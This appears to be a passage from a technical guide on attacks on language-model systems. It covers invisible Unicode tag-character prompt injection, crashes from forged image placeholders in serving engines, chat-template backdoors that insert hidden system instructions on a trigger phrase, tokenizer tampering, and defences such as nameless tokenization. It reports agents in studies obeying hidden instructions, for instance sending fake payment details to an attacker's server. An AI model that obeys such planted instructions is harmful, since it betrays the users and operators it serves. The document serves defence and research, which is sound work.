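The Welsh flag emoji is a legitimate use of tag characters. It has no code point of its own, so software builds it from a black flag emoji followed by a series of invisible tag letters.

| Code point | Character | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | Black flag | none |
| U+E0067 | Tag g | g (U+0067) |
| U+E0062 | Tag b | b (U+0062) |
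| U+E0077 | Tag w | w (U+0077) |
| U+E006C | Tag l | l (U+006C) |
| U+E0073 | Tag s | s (U+0073) |
| U+E007F | End of tag sequence | none |

The letters "gbwls" stand for Great Britain, Wales. A person sees one flag, while the software receives seven code points.

Unicode's tag block mirrors ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Adding E0000 (in hexadecimal) to the code point of any printable ASCII character gives its invisible counterpart. Unicode's designers originally intended the block for labelling the language of a text. Tag letters can modify a flag emoji placed before them, but without one, most programs display nothing. Security researchers call the use of such characters to hide text "ASCII smuggling".

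If the tourism site in the museum example added a sentence in tag letters after "Sunday 10 am to 5 pm", a developer who opened the page would see only the opening hours, but the model's input would also contain the added sentence.

A tokenizer based on bytes can represent any character, including one its developers never considered. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode as bytes, each tag character takes four bytes. The first two are the same throughout the block, and the last two identify the letter. According to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*, the tokenizer splits hidden text back into tags and the original characters, which the model then reassembles into the message. This description is simplified, because the bytes of a tag letter do not include the byte of the ordinary letter. The model must have learned which tag corresponds to which letter,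 and Rehberger suggests it learned this from tag characters in its training data.

The gap weakens any safeguard that relies on a person reading the text first. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) examined one such safeguard, the dialog in which users approve a tool. The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. Each tool has a description, which the user sees once in the approval dialog and the agent's software gives to the model on every turn. The protocol does not require the text shown to the user to match the text given to the model.

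Rashidi tried eight ways of planting instructions in this material, and all eight got the instructions into the model's context. Four got past a filter that searched for suspicious phrases, but only tag characters got past both the filter and the human reviewer. The results were the same with three independently written server libraries. The experiment did not test whether a model would follow the instructions.

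Displays also vary in whether they show invisible characters. When Rehberger opened a file of tag characters in the code editor Windsurf, the file looked empty, but a small preview pane showed the hidden text. Rashidi proposes making approval dialogs show exactly what the model will receive.

The same gap can help the person who wrote the text. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes hiding tag characters in a course assignment so that an instructor can recognise answers copied from a model.

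### Discovery and product fixes

Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, made the technique public on 11 January 2024. He pasted harmless-looking text into ChatGPT, and instructions hidden in the text made ChatGPT call the image generator DALL-E. Another user soon found that Grok was affected too.

Rehberger followed on 14 January, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*. His Embrace The Red post, *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, came with a program that reveals hidden tags. He also showed that a model can write invisible text, so users may copy or forward a reply without noticing the data hidden in it. He therefore advised developers to filter both prompts and responses. ("Covert channels, masking and forged control tokens" discusses whether invisible text in replies is a covert channel.)

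Companies addressed invisible characters at different times and in different parts of their systems. Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT website stopped processing the characters before its programming interface did. Microsoft began removing them from Copilot's input in late September 2024. In 2025, Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* that OpenAI generally dealt with the problem in the model or its interface. Grok and models from Google and Anthropic were still susceptible. The coding agents Amp and Amazon Q Developer removed the characters themselves.

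The security company FireTail tested chat products twice. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports the 2025 results for tag characters, and FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) covers a related way of hiding instructions with emojis.

| Product | Tag characters, 2025 | Emoji smuggling, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
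| Grok | Vulnerable | Vulnerable on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Resisted |
| ChatGPT | Resisted | Resisted |
| Claude | Resisted | Resisted |
| Copilot | Resisted | – |
| Meta's assistant | – | Resisted |

FireTail reported the tag problem to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google replied that it would take no action, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. In Google's view, the attack "can only result in social engineering", that is, deceiving a person. FireTail's main example fits that description. An attacker sends a calendar invitation with an innocent title, and Gemini reads the hidden text when it describes the event to the user, as vict0ni explains in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*. Google's description is too narrow for an agent with tools, because Rehberger's hidden text in Windsurf made the agent call a web tool without deceiving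 anyone.

In 2025, FireTail found Claude resistant, while Rehberger listed Anthropic's models as susceptible. Both can be right because a filter in one product does not protect another product that uses the same model. FireTail tested a finished chat product, and Rehberger tested agents that other companies had built on the models.

Even products from the same company can handle invisible characters differently. In *Scary Agent Skills* (Embrace The Red, February 2026), Rehberger used invisible characters to hide instructions in a Skill, a file that teaches an agent how to do a particular task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, followed them and ran a command. When he repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. He could not tell whether Anthropic had made the change on purpose, and he found no such protection for Skills on claude.ai.

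### Receiving, decoding and obeying

An attack with hidden text succeeds only if the model receives the characters, decodes them, and follows the instructions they spell out. Product tests usually report only whether the whole attack worked. Tests of Windsurf revealed more because it offers several models in the same software. Its own SWE-1 model seemed to receive the tag characters but could not interpret them, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 decoded them and followed the instructions.

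*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured this more systematically with 30 trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to give a different answer. An output counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. The instructions were encoded in either tag characters or a binary code of zero-width characters, and each model was tested with and without a tool for running Python. Hints in the system prompt ranged from none to complete decoding rules. The table shows average compliance across both encodings and all hint levels.

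| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helps because a model can write a short program to decode the characters rather than having to recognise them itself. But the averages depend heavily on the hints. With no hint, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and 0% to 11% with it. With both the tool and decoding rules, compliance reached 98% to 100% in the worst cases. Someone who controls only a web page cannot add decoding rules to the system prompt, so the no-hint figures are closer to the risk from an ordinary web page than the high figures, which show what the models could do.

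The low figures may still understate the danger for agents. Graves hid the instruction inside a question that had an obvious visible answer, whereas Rehberger put his in a file the agent was supposed to follow. Rehberger also only needed to show that the attack could work, and he notes that success depends on the model and on where the text is placed.

The encoding that worked best differed between the two companies' models. With the tool and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Graves suspects that differences between the tokenizers are the cause. For GPT-5.2, a simpler explanation is that OpenAI filters out tag characters before they reach the model, because a program that received them could decode them at least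 as easily as a binary code. Rehberger had already reported such a filter. The test cannot show which explanation is right, because customers cannot see the token identifiers that the model receives.

A model that decodes a hidden instruction does not always obey it. When the hidden text began with a command to ignore all previous instructions, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% on Claude Opus 4 but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% on Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is uneven because every case with this command included full decoding rules, while many of the others had weaker hints or none. The extra hints alone might explain Sonnet's rise, but Opus complied less often despite them, which suggests that it decoded some of the commands and declined to follow them.

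Graves published these results in March 2026, so they do not cover models released since then.

### Tag characters in phishing mail

The largest known use of tag characters was to evade phishing detection, not to instruct models. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) describe it in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*. Their team at Microsoft was looking for hidden prompt injections in email, and its first detection rule flagged any message that contained a tag character.

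The rule kept matching legitimate mail that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After the team excluded those three sequences, most of the remaining matches came from mail-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique. A sudden rise in matches would therefore suggest abuse.

The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. About 96% of the flagged volume came from senders whose names suggested business loans and funding. The mail stopped almost completely at weekends, and the heavy use of tag characters lasted until 15 May.

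The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft gives two peak dates, 11 and 26 February. The dates are compatible because the chart showing a peak of over 2.3 million messages on 11 February covers only about a week on either side of the jump on 9 February, so it leaves out the higher peak of 2.37 million on 26 February.

The researchers examined a sample of the messages and found no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible tag space inside words such as "funding". Recipients still saw the normal word, but a filter searching for the exact string "funding" would miss it. The extra character can also mislead a machine learning filter, because the tokenizer may produce "fun", an unfamiliar piece and "ding" instead of the usual token. This is the reverse of ASCII smuggling, which hides text from people but leaves it readable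 by software.

The trick had little effect on Microsoft's own filters. Over 99% of the messages triggered protections that did not depend on the tag characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation. Microsoft's software can also convert a message to an image and read the visible text from it. The study does not show how many messages got past other companies' filters.

A count of tag characters is therefore a poor measure of attacks on AI systems. Rehberger searched two public collections of Skills in February 2026 and also found invisible characters, but nothing that looked like hidden instructions. Most of the characters were parts of emojis, and a few were test cases for security scanners.

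Hidden sentences and split words also produce different patterns of tag characters. Rehberger's scanner gives a high-severity warning for more than ten tag characters in a row, which distinguishes a hidden sentence from a flag emoji with six. One tag space inside "funding" would not trigger that warning, although the scanner has another for files with more than 100 scattered characters. Cisco's sample rule counts all tag characters in a text, so two Welsh flags would be enough to trigger it.

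### The cost of removing them

Microsoft advises developers to "normalize before you match", meaning that software should remove or replace invisible characters before it searches a text. In Unicode, normalisation has a narrower meaning. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2025) describes it as a way of giving equivalent strings the same binary form, for instance when an accented letter can be one character or two. Variation selectors and the joiners between emojis survive all of the standard forms, according to EmojiFYI's *Unicode Normalization Forms*, so developers cannot rely on standard normalisation to stop hidden text.

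Deleting every invisible character would work better against hidden text, but it would damage legitimate writing:

- Without tag characters, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales all become the same black flag.
- Without zero-width joiners, an emoji made of several parts falls apart into separate pictures, and some words in Indic scripts no longer display correctly.
- Without variation selectors, a red heart may turn into a plain black symbol.
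- Without direction controls, passages that mix Arabic or Hebrew with English can appear in the wrong order.

Tag characters are the easiest to remove because their only common use is in three flag emoji. A filter can keep those flags by allowing only their exact sequences. *Unicode Emoji* (Davis and Holbrook, 2025) defines the general form as an emoji, one or more tag characters and an end tag, with no limit on length. A filter that accepted everything of that form would also accept a sentence hidden between an emoji and an end tag. Zero-width characters are harder to filter because the same joiner can be necessary in one word and suspicious in another. Graves recommends looking for the patterns that encodings produce instead of banning whole categories.

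Software has to delete invisible characters before it searches a message for the written forms of control tokens. If it searches first, it can miss one that invisible characters have split, and the later deletion then joins the pieces.

A filter with a correct list of characters to delete can still fail because of how a programming language stores text. Java stores each tag character as two halves. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows that an attacker can place a spare half on either side of a complete tag character. When the filter deletes the complete character, the spare halves form a new one, which the filter misses because it has already passed that point in the text. The article recommends also deleting unpaired halves and repeating the process until the text stops changing.

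## Faults in templates, tokenizers and serving software

The software around a model also acts on control tokens, so an attacker doesn't always have to persuade the model. A single misplaced control token can crash a server. Someone who supplies the template or the tokenizer file can change what a model reads without altering its weights. Compatibility errors can also damage the structure of a prompt without an attack.

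### What each stage assumes

A request passes through several programs before reaching the model, and the reply passes through another on its way back. Each program relies on the earlier ones to have handled the control tokens correctly.

| Stage | Task | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Joins the messages and adds markers | Messages and options arrive in the expected form |
| Tokenizer | Converts the text into identifiers | Only the template wrote the markers, and the vocabulary file is correct |
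| Multimodal processor | Prepares images and videos for the model | Every image has a placeholder in the text |
| Inference engine | Works out each token's position and runs the model | Every placeholder has an image or video |
| Output parser | Finds reasoning and tool calls in the reply | The model used the exact format it learned |

Some models merge the first two stages. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that a Python program builds the token sequence directly for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. vLLM's version of this program treats text from users and tools as ordinary content, so the tokenizer does not have to determine a marker's source.

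### Placeholders for images that do not exist

*Token Injection*, a talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference in December 2025, showed that a short text message could crash several serving engines if it contained the written form of an image or video placeholder and the request had no image or video attached.

The fault in vLLM involved Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images. This model gives each piece of an image a position with three parts (time, height and width), so the engine needs the dimensions of every image before it can number the tokens. It keeps those dimensions in a list. Suppose the token sequence marks k images and the request supplied m:

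1. The tokenizer converts the typed placeholder into its reserved identifier.
2. The engine counts the placeholders in the sequence and gets k.
3. It reads one entry from the list of dimensions for each placeholder.
4. In a normal request k = m. Here k is at least 1 and m is 0, so the engine tries to read the first entry of an empty list.
5. The program raises an error that no other part of vLLM handles.

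vLLM does catch the opposite mistake, an image without a placeholder, and the error message quoted in the forum thread *Multimodal inference guideline?* explains what is probably missing. The affected versions had no equivalent check for a placeholder without an image, perhaps because their developers expected only the template to write placeholders.

The engines failed in different ways, as the demonstrations in the talk showed.

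| Engine | Model | Effect | Status in the slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | One request crashed the engine | Fixed |
| TensorRT-LLM | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | The first request corrupted the engine's state, and the second crashed the GPU worker | No response |
| Ollama | Gemma 3 | One request made the engine read memory outside its bounds and crash | No response |

A single engine often serves many customers, so a crash interrupts other customers' requests as well as the attacker's. In some of the other open-source systems that Ding and colleagues tested, only the sender's request failed. In vLLM, the sender gets a server error, and in some deployments the worker process also exits, reducing capacity until somebody restarts it, according to Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders*, a copy of the project's security advisory.

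The attack also affected commercial platforms, including Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Ding and colleagues reported their findings in July and August 2025. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA fixed the problem. Meta classified it as "self-DoS", meaning attackers could interrupt only their own service. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine learning framework, did not consider it a vulnerability. The slides list no response from SGLang or Hugging Face's serving engine.

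There is evidence that these faults can cause denial of service, but little evidence that they can do more. The talk's abstract, reproduced in Thinkst's *Token Injection* (2025), also lists "inference manipulation" as a consequence. Ding and colleagues used automatically generated test requests to look for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, and found none. They could not inspect the internals of the systems they tested this way, and they think the question needs deeper research.

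The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), followed in May 2026 and lists versions from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as affected. This conflicts with the slides, which had already marked vLLM as fixed in December 2025. The record is the better guide for operators because it names the version that contains the fix. The advisory rates the severity as high, while the record gives it a medium score of 6.5 out of 10 because the fault affects availability but does not expose or alter data. The record listed no known exploitation when it was published.

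A bounds check would prevent this crash, but typed text could still become a placeholder, and other code may rely on the same assumption. Ding and colleagues recommend removing or neutralising special tokens in user text. They add that Hugging Face's library has its own protection, presumably `split_special_tokens`, but that almost no open-weight model uses it and that inference engines fail to start when it is on.

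Users could trigger the same fault by accident. The advisory's example is a harmless question about a picture, where the text contains a placeholder but no picture is attached. Someone who pasted part of a model's technical documentation into a chat could send similar input.

### Templates that run code on the server

Most chat templates are programs, though people often treat them as formatting files. They are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and text operations, and the serving engine runs them on every request. Templates need these features to handle tools, images and optional reasoning, but the features also give whoever writes the template some control over the server and the prompt.

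A malicious chat template can give an attacker complete control of the server if the serving engine does not restrict what templates may do. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, describes such a fault in the SGLang serving engine in *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates*. An attacker could publish a model file whose template contained Python code. Once a victim loaded the model, a request to SGLang's reranking function, which orders documents by relevance, would run that code on the server.

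The cause was the lack of a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks a template from reaching the rest of the system. The maintainers did not respond while CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* rates the fault's severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. Python software for running llama.cpp models had a similar fault in 2024.

Users may also influence a template through options in their requests. OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025) describes how large requests with crafted template options could make vLLM unavailable, because the engine used the options before fully checking them.

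A sandbox keeps a template from running arbitrary code but not from adding misleading text to the prompt, because templates are designed to add text to the prompt.

### Backdoors in altered templates

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested what an attacker could do with that ability. ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists a shorter version as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*. Developers usually release a model's full weights, and volunteers convert them into smaller files that run on ordinary computers. GGUF, the most common format for these files, stores the weights, tokenizer and template together. The attacker in the paper republishes a model in this way, changing only the template before uploading the file to a public site. The attacker has no access to the training data, the training process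 or the victim's servers.

The altered template looks for a trigger, such as a phrase that users are likely to type anyway. If the phrase appears, the template adds a hidden system instruction. If T is the original template and T′ the altered one, then

T′(m) = T(m) for every conversation m without the trigger.

The model receives the same prompt in both cases, so testing its behaviour can reveal the change only if a test happens to include the trigger. If the museum had downloaded such a file for its visitor assistant, most visitors would get normal answers, but a few would get answers shaped by an instruction that neither they nor the museum had written.

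The attacker does not need to forge control tokens in this attack, because the template puts real ones around the hidden instruction, as it does for every other system message. An encoder that keeps typed text from becoming control tokens therefore offers no protection, and a model trained to follow system messages will tend to follow the hidden instruction too.

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families on factual questions. They used the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger in the prompt, and asked 500 questions under each of these four conditions. The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers.

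| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy, altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of all eighteen | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The trigger alone and the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address. The models did so visibly in about 90% of answers and inside an invisible HTML comment in 81%. Three of the models gave similar results on four engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), as expected when every engine runs the same template.

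These figures largely measure how well a model follows a system instruction. Better instruction-following may explain why the largest Llama and Qwen2.5 models did worst, although Fogel and colleagues did not establish that it was the cause. The new finding is that a file from a stranger can place such an instruction in the most trusted part of the prompt.

The method also worked on agents in AgentDojo's simulated settings, where the attacker's task succeeded in 68.9% of triggered cases on gpt-oss-20b, 60.9% on Mistral-8B and 19.2% on Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it succeeded in at most 0.8% of cases. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. Whenever the attack succeeded on Qwen3-8B, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so an operator who read the reasoning could have noticed the attack.

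A defence that puts delimiters around tool output made no measurable difference. It was unlikely to help because it protects against instructions in tool results, and the injected instruction arrived in a system message. On another benchmark, a warning in the prompt lowered the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also ran two small demonstrations with real agent software. A shopping agent sent fake payment details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout. A coding agent added the attacker's script to a web application when the developer used a particular everyday phrase, and left it out when the phrase was absent.

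### How common altered templates are

Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files that the researchers uploaded and later removed. The scanners look for malware and unsafe data loading, whereas a template is plain text with ordinary program logic. In June 2025, Hugging Face told the researchers that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, an application for running models locally, replied that users were responsible for reviewing the models they download.

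The only large search so far suggests that attackers are not using the method much. For the data-analysis company Splunk, Hodgkinson extracted the metadata of about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face (*Trust at Inference Time*, counts from January 2026). After removing duplicates and irrelevant differences, he inspected about 50 templates and found none that was malicious. Most differences from the published versions were stylistic or came from adapting a model to other software.

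It is hard to judge how complete that search was. Hodgkinson inspected only 50 templates and doesn't explain exactly which differences he set aside. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, and a backdoor can take fewer than ten lines in a template of several hundred. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) leaves open how common altered templates are. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, sells a product that detects them.

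### Altered tokenizer files

The tokenizer's vocabulary is usually a text file that anyone with write access can edit. The model's weights depend on each token identifier keeping its meaning, but common software does not check that the file still matches the weights.

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* distinguishes two attacks that break the correspondence between text and token identifiers. An encoding attack changes the model's input. In NVIDIA's example, the tokenizer gives the word "deny" the identifier for "allow", so an instruction to deny access reaches the model as an instruction to allow it. A decoding attack changes the output text. The model produces the identifier for "deny", but the tokenizer converts it to "allow".

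The attacker needs write access to the published repository, the copy on the victim's machine, or the process that builds the server's software. This access is hard to get when attacking a particular company. It is much easier to get for someone who publishes a modified model and waits for downloads, which is the scenario described in *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026).

Divyanshu, of HiddenLayer, demonstrated decoding attacks on agents. Changing the text of a single vocabulary entry could redirect web addresses, replace a command or add a second tool call after each genuine one. The model chose the right action, but the tokenizer altered it before the tool received it. Safety training cannot prevent this, because the change happens after the model has generated its output. The attack works with three common file formats and survives fine-tuning, which normally leaves the vocabulary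 unchanged.

The two articles show that the attacks are possible but give no success rates, and neither tests changing a control token. Control tokens have entries in the same file, so altering it could in principle also interfere with message boundaries.

Some tokenizer changes are accidental. TrendAI's *When Tokenizers Drift* lists bugs and configuration errors among the causes of what it calls tokenization drift, in which a model still appears to work while its costs rise or its performance falls.

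### What a deployer can verify

Templates and vocabularies are much easier to inspect than weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from a downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one the model's developer published. This would reveal an added condition even if its purpose was disguised. The group released a tool that makes the comparison and can stop a deployment when the two templates differ.

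Companies often have good reasons to change a template, such as adding their own system prompt or supporting a tool, and each such change would cause an alarm. A company can avoid most of these alarms by approving its own version once and comparing later copies with it, but someone still has to read that version carefully before approving it.

A scanner can instead search for suspicious logic, such as a condition that checks the user's words before adding system text. Fogel and colleagues think this would have caught their own altered files. They acknowledge that an attacker who expected a scan could disguise the logic, so a clean scan is weaker evidence of safety than a match with the original file.

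For tokenizers, a deployer can compare the vocabulary with the developer's copy and check that sample texts produce the expected identifiers. The samples alone are not enough, because an attacker may have changed a word they do not contain. NVIDIA advises checking files when the software loads them as well as when they arrive, since someone could alter the stored copy or point the software to a different one. ("What an input audit should cover" deals with recording file versions and hashes.)

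Fogel would also like model developers to sign their templates cryptographically, so that software could detect changes automatically. A signature would prove where a template came from, but the template might still not work with a particular engine.

### When the official files do not work together

Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, failed with its official template on vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of 4,000 requests, many of which should have triggered a tool call.

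| Setup | Tool calls attempted | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM 0.11.0, original files | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The main cause was a missing assistant header. Kimi K2's template added this header to the end of the prompt only if the engine passed a particular option. For security reasons, vLLM passed only options that the tokenizer's code explicitly declared. Kimi K2's tokenizer code accepted this option without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without an error. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model often continued the text instead of answering or calling a tool.

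Two smaller faults made the problem worse. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's programming notation into the prompt. The output parser also rejected tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format. The model sometimes produced such identifiers when similar ones appeared earlier in the conversation.

The fixes raised the number of valid tool calls more than fourfold. The article gives the final figure as 971 in its text and 1,007 in its table. The final test included several fixes, so it does not show how much each contributed, but building the prompt outside vLLM had already resolved most of the failures. Many of the remaining errors occurred instead because the model called tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's own service prevents this by limiting which tokens the model can generate.

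The original setup produced no warning, and someone who tried a few conversations might have concluded that the model was bad at using tools. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* lists differences between the public template and the model developer's own service among the things the company tests before offering a model.

A similar mismatch between programs can duplicate the start token. Llama 3's template writes a start-of-text token, and the tokenizer adds another by default, as in Karpathy's example. A developer who renders the template as text and then tokenizes it without changing that setting gets two. The sequence looks normal in a text log that omits special tokens, but the model's training data probably contained few like it.

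If an end marker is missing from the prompt, one message runs into the next. The engine may also fail to stop at the end of a reply if it checks for a different end token from the one the model learned to produce. The model can then go on to write the user's next message and answer that as well.

Using another model's template replaces all the boundaries the model learned in training, which can also make it less safe. ChatBug, a study cited by Fogel and colleagues, found that a mismatch between the training format and the format in use could make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. An operator who swaps templates to fix a formatting problem should therefore repeat the safety tests.

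A routine update can also make a tokenizer start converting special tokens quoted in documents about chat formats into their identifiers. Moonshot changed Kimi K2's tokenizer on 15 July 2025 so that special tokens written as text, such as the end-of-sequence marker "[EOS]", could be converted this way, according to its changelog as reproduced by FriendliAI. "[EOS]" is common in machine learning papers and tutorials.

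## Keeping control tokens and content apart

Databases mixed commands with outside text long before language models did, and programmers found a reliable fix. Applications send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a museum's ticket system looks up bookings by surname, and builds each command by pasting the visitor's text between two quotation marks. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor can type a quotation mark to end the surname early, and the database then reads the rest of the text as part of the command.

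The cure is a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement:

1. The ticket system sends the command with an empty slot where the surname belongs.
2. The database works out the structure of the command, which is then fixed.
3. The ticket system sends the surname separately.
4. The database compares the surname with its stored records and never looks for commands inside it.

A quotation mark in the surname is now just an odd character in a name.

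In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) trace the same fault back to early payphones. A 2600 Hz tone on the voice line signalled to the exchange that the caller had hung up, and callers learned to phone for free by playing the tone into the handset with a toy whistle. Telephone companies eventually moved such signals to a separate channel. Chen and colleagues similarly want language models to take instructions and data as two separate inputs.

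### Where the comparison fails

A parameterised query guarantees that no value can change the structure of the command and that the database never executes a value. An encoder that meets the safety condition from "How typed text becomes a control token" provides something like the first guarantee, because message text cannot produce a reserved identifier, but it cannot provide the second. If the tourism page contains a plain English request for the assistant to email the conversation to a stranger, the encoder produces only ordinary tokens and every message boundary stays intact, but the model may still send the email.

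David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from everything in its input. He thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

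He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who has fewer. His main advice is to limit what the model can do with ordinary software controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. For instance, the museum could switch off the email tool in any conversation where the assistant has opened an outside web page. Such limits reduce the damage from a successful injection, while the defences below are meant to make injections less likely to succeed.

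### Why a developer's own delimiters are not a boundary

The simplest attempt at separation is to put untrusted text between delimiters, such as rows of backticks, and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. A 2023 training course that OpenAI helped to produce recommended this. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, defeated the course's example in two ways, the first of which was to type the delimiter inside the untrusted text. Developers can prevent this first attack by deleting delimiters from the text or by generating a random one for each request.

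His other attack contained no delimiters. The text included an answer to the developer's request, as if the model had already finished the task, and then a new instruction, which the model followed. Random delimiters would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to guess them.

A delimiter is a boundary only if outsiders cannot write it and the program reading the input always enforces it. A database parser has a fixed grammar that forces it to treat quotation marks as boundaries. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model has no such grammar. Delimiters may still lower the success rate of attacks, and David C recommends marking outside text for that reason.

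### Four ways to treat a marker in a message

Software that finds the written form of a control token in a web page can delete it (stripping), replace it with a neutral placeholder (masking), or swap its characters for similar ones so the tokenizer does not recognise it (escaping). All three methods change the text and need a complete list of markers. Stripping also makes the original text unrecoverable from the output, because, as Zhan and colleagues note, StruQ's filter gives the same result whether or not a marker was present.

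The fourth method encodes template text and message text separately, without changing the characters, so that only the template can produce control tokens.

Yang and colleagues call their version nameless tokenization, because control tokens keep their identifiers and input vectors but lose their written forms. They first make a second copy of the tokenizer for ordinary text. In that copy, they empty the table of added tokens and remove the step that inserts start and end tokens automatically. The vocabulary and the byte-pair encoding stay the same. For each request, the software then works as follows:

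1. It runs the chat template with a placeholder where each message's text would go.
2. It cuts the result at every control token the template wrote, and puts the identifiers of those tokens directly into the sequence.
3. It replaces the placeholders with the real messages.
4. It passes each stretch of text between two control tokens to the second tokenizer. A stretch includes role names and line breaks as well as message text.
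5. It joins all the identifiers in their original order.

If the tourism page contains the written form of Qwen's message-end marker, the marker becomes ordinary tokens. The software has already placed every control token, and it then runs the page through a tokenizer with no entry for that marker. The model can still read the marker as text.

Message text cannot produce control tokens under this method, because the emptied table was the only route from text to their identifiers. Byte-pair encoding can only produce identifiers from the ordinary range. The guarantee holds for every possible text, so no one has to list dangerous ones. None of the 16,415 disguised markers in Yang and colleagues' audit produced a control token under this method.

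Kimi-K2 needs extra handling because five of its tool-protocol markers have identifiers inside the ordinary range. Zhan and colleagues treat tokenization as a search for a path through the text, where each step is one token. They remove every step that uses a reserved identifier and take the shortest path left. A path always remains because the vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes.

Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and warn that calling the byte-pair encoder directly to avoid the table also skips the steps that prepare the text. Leading spaces disappear, some accents are lost, and an emoji produces no tokens, all without an error. A test that used only control-token strings would not reveal the problem.

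Separate encoding works only if the software can identify which text came from outside, so it offers no protection if another program joins the messages into one string before they arrive.

### The delimiter fidelity test

To compare how much the four methods reduce accuracy, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the model's own control tokens in written form, like a log file from a chat server. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first control token, count the control tokens, or replace each one with the word "REDACTED". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five models.

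| Treatment of message text | Copy | Name first | Count | Redact | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tokenizer | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Stripping | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escaping | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

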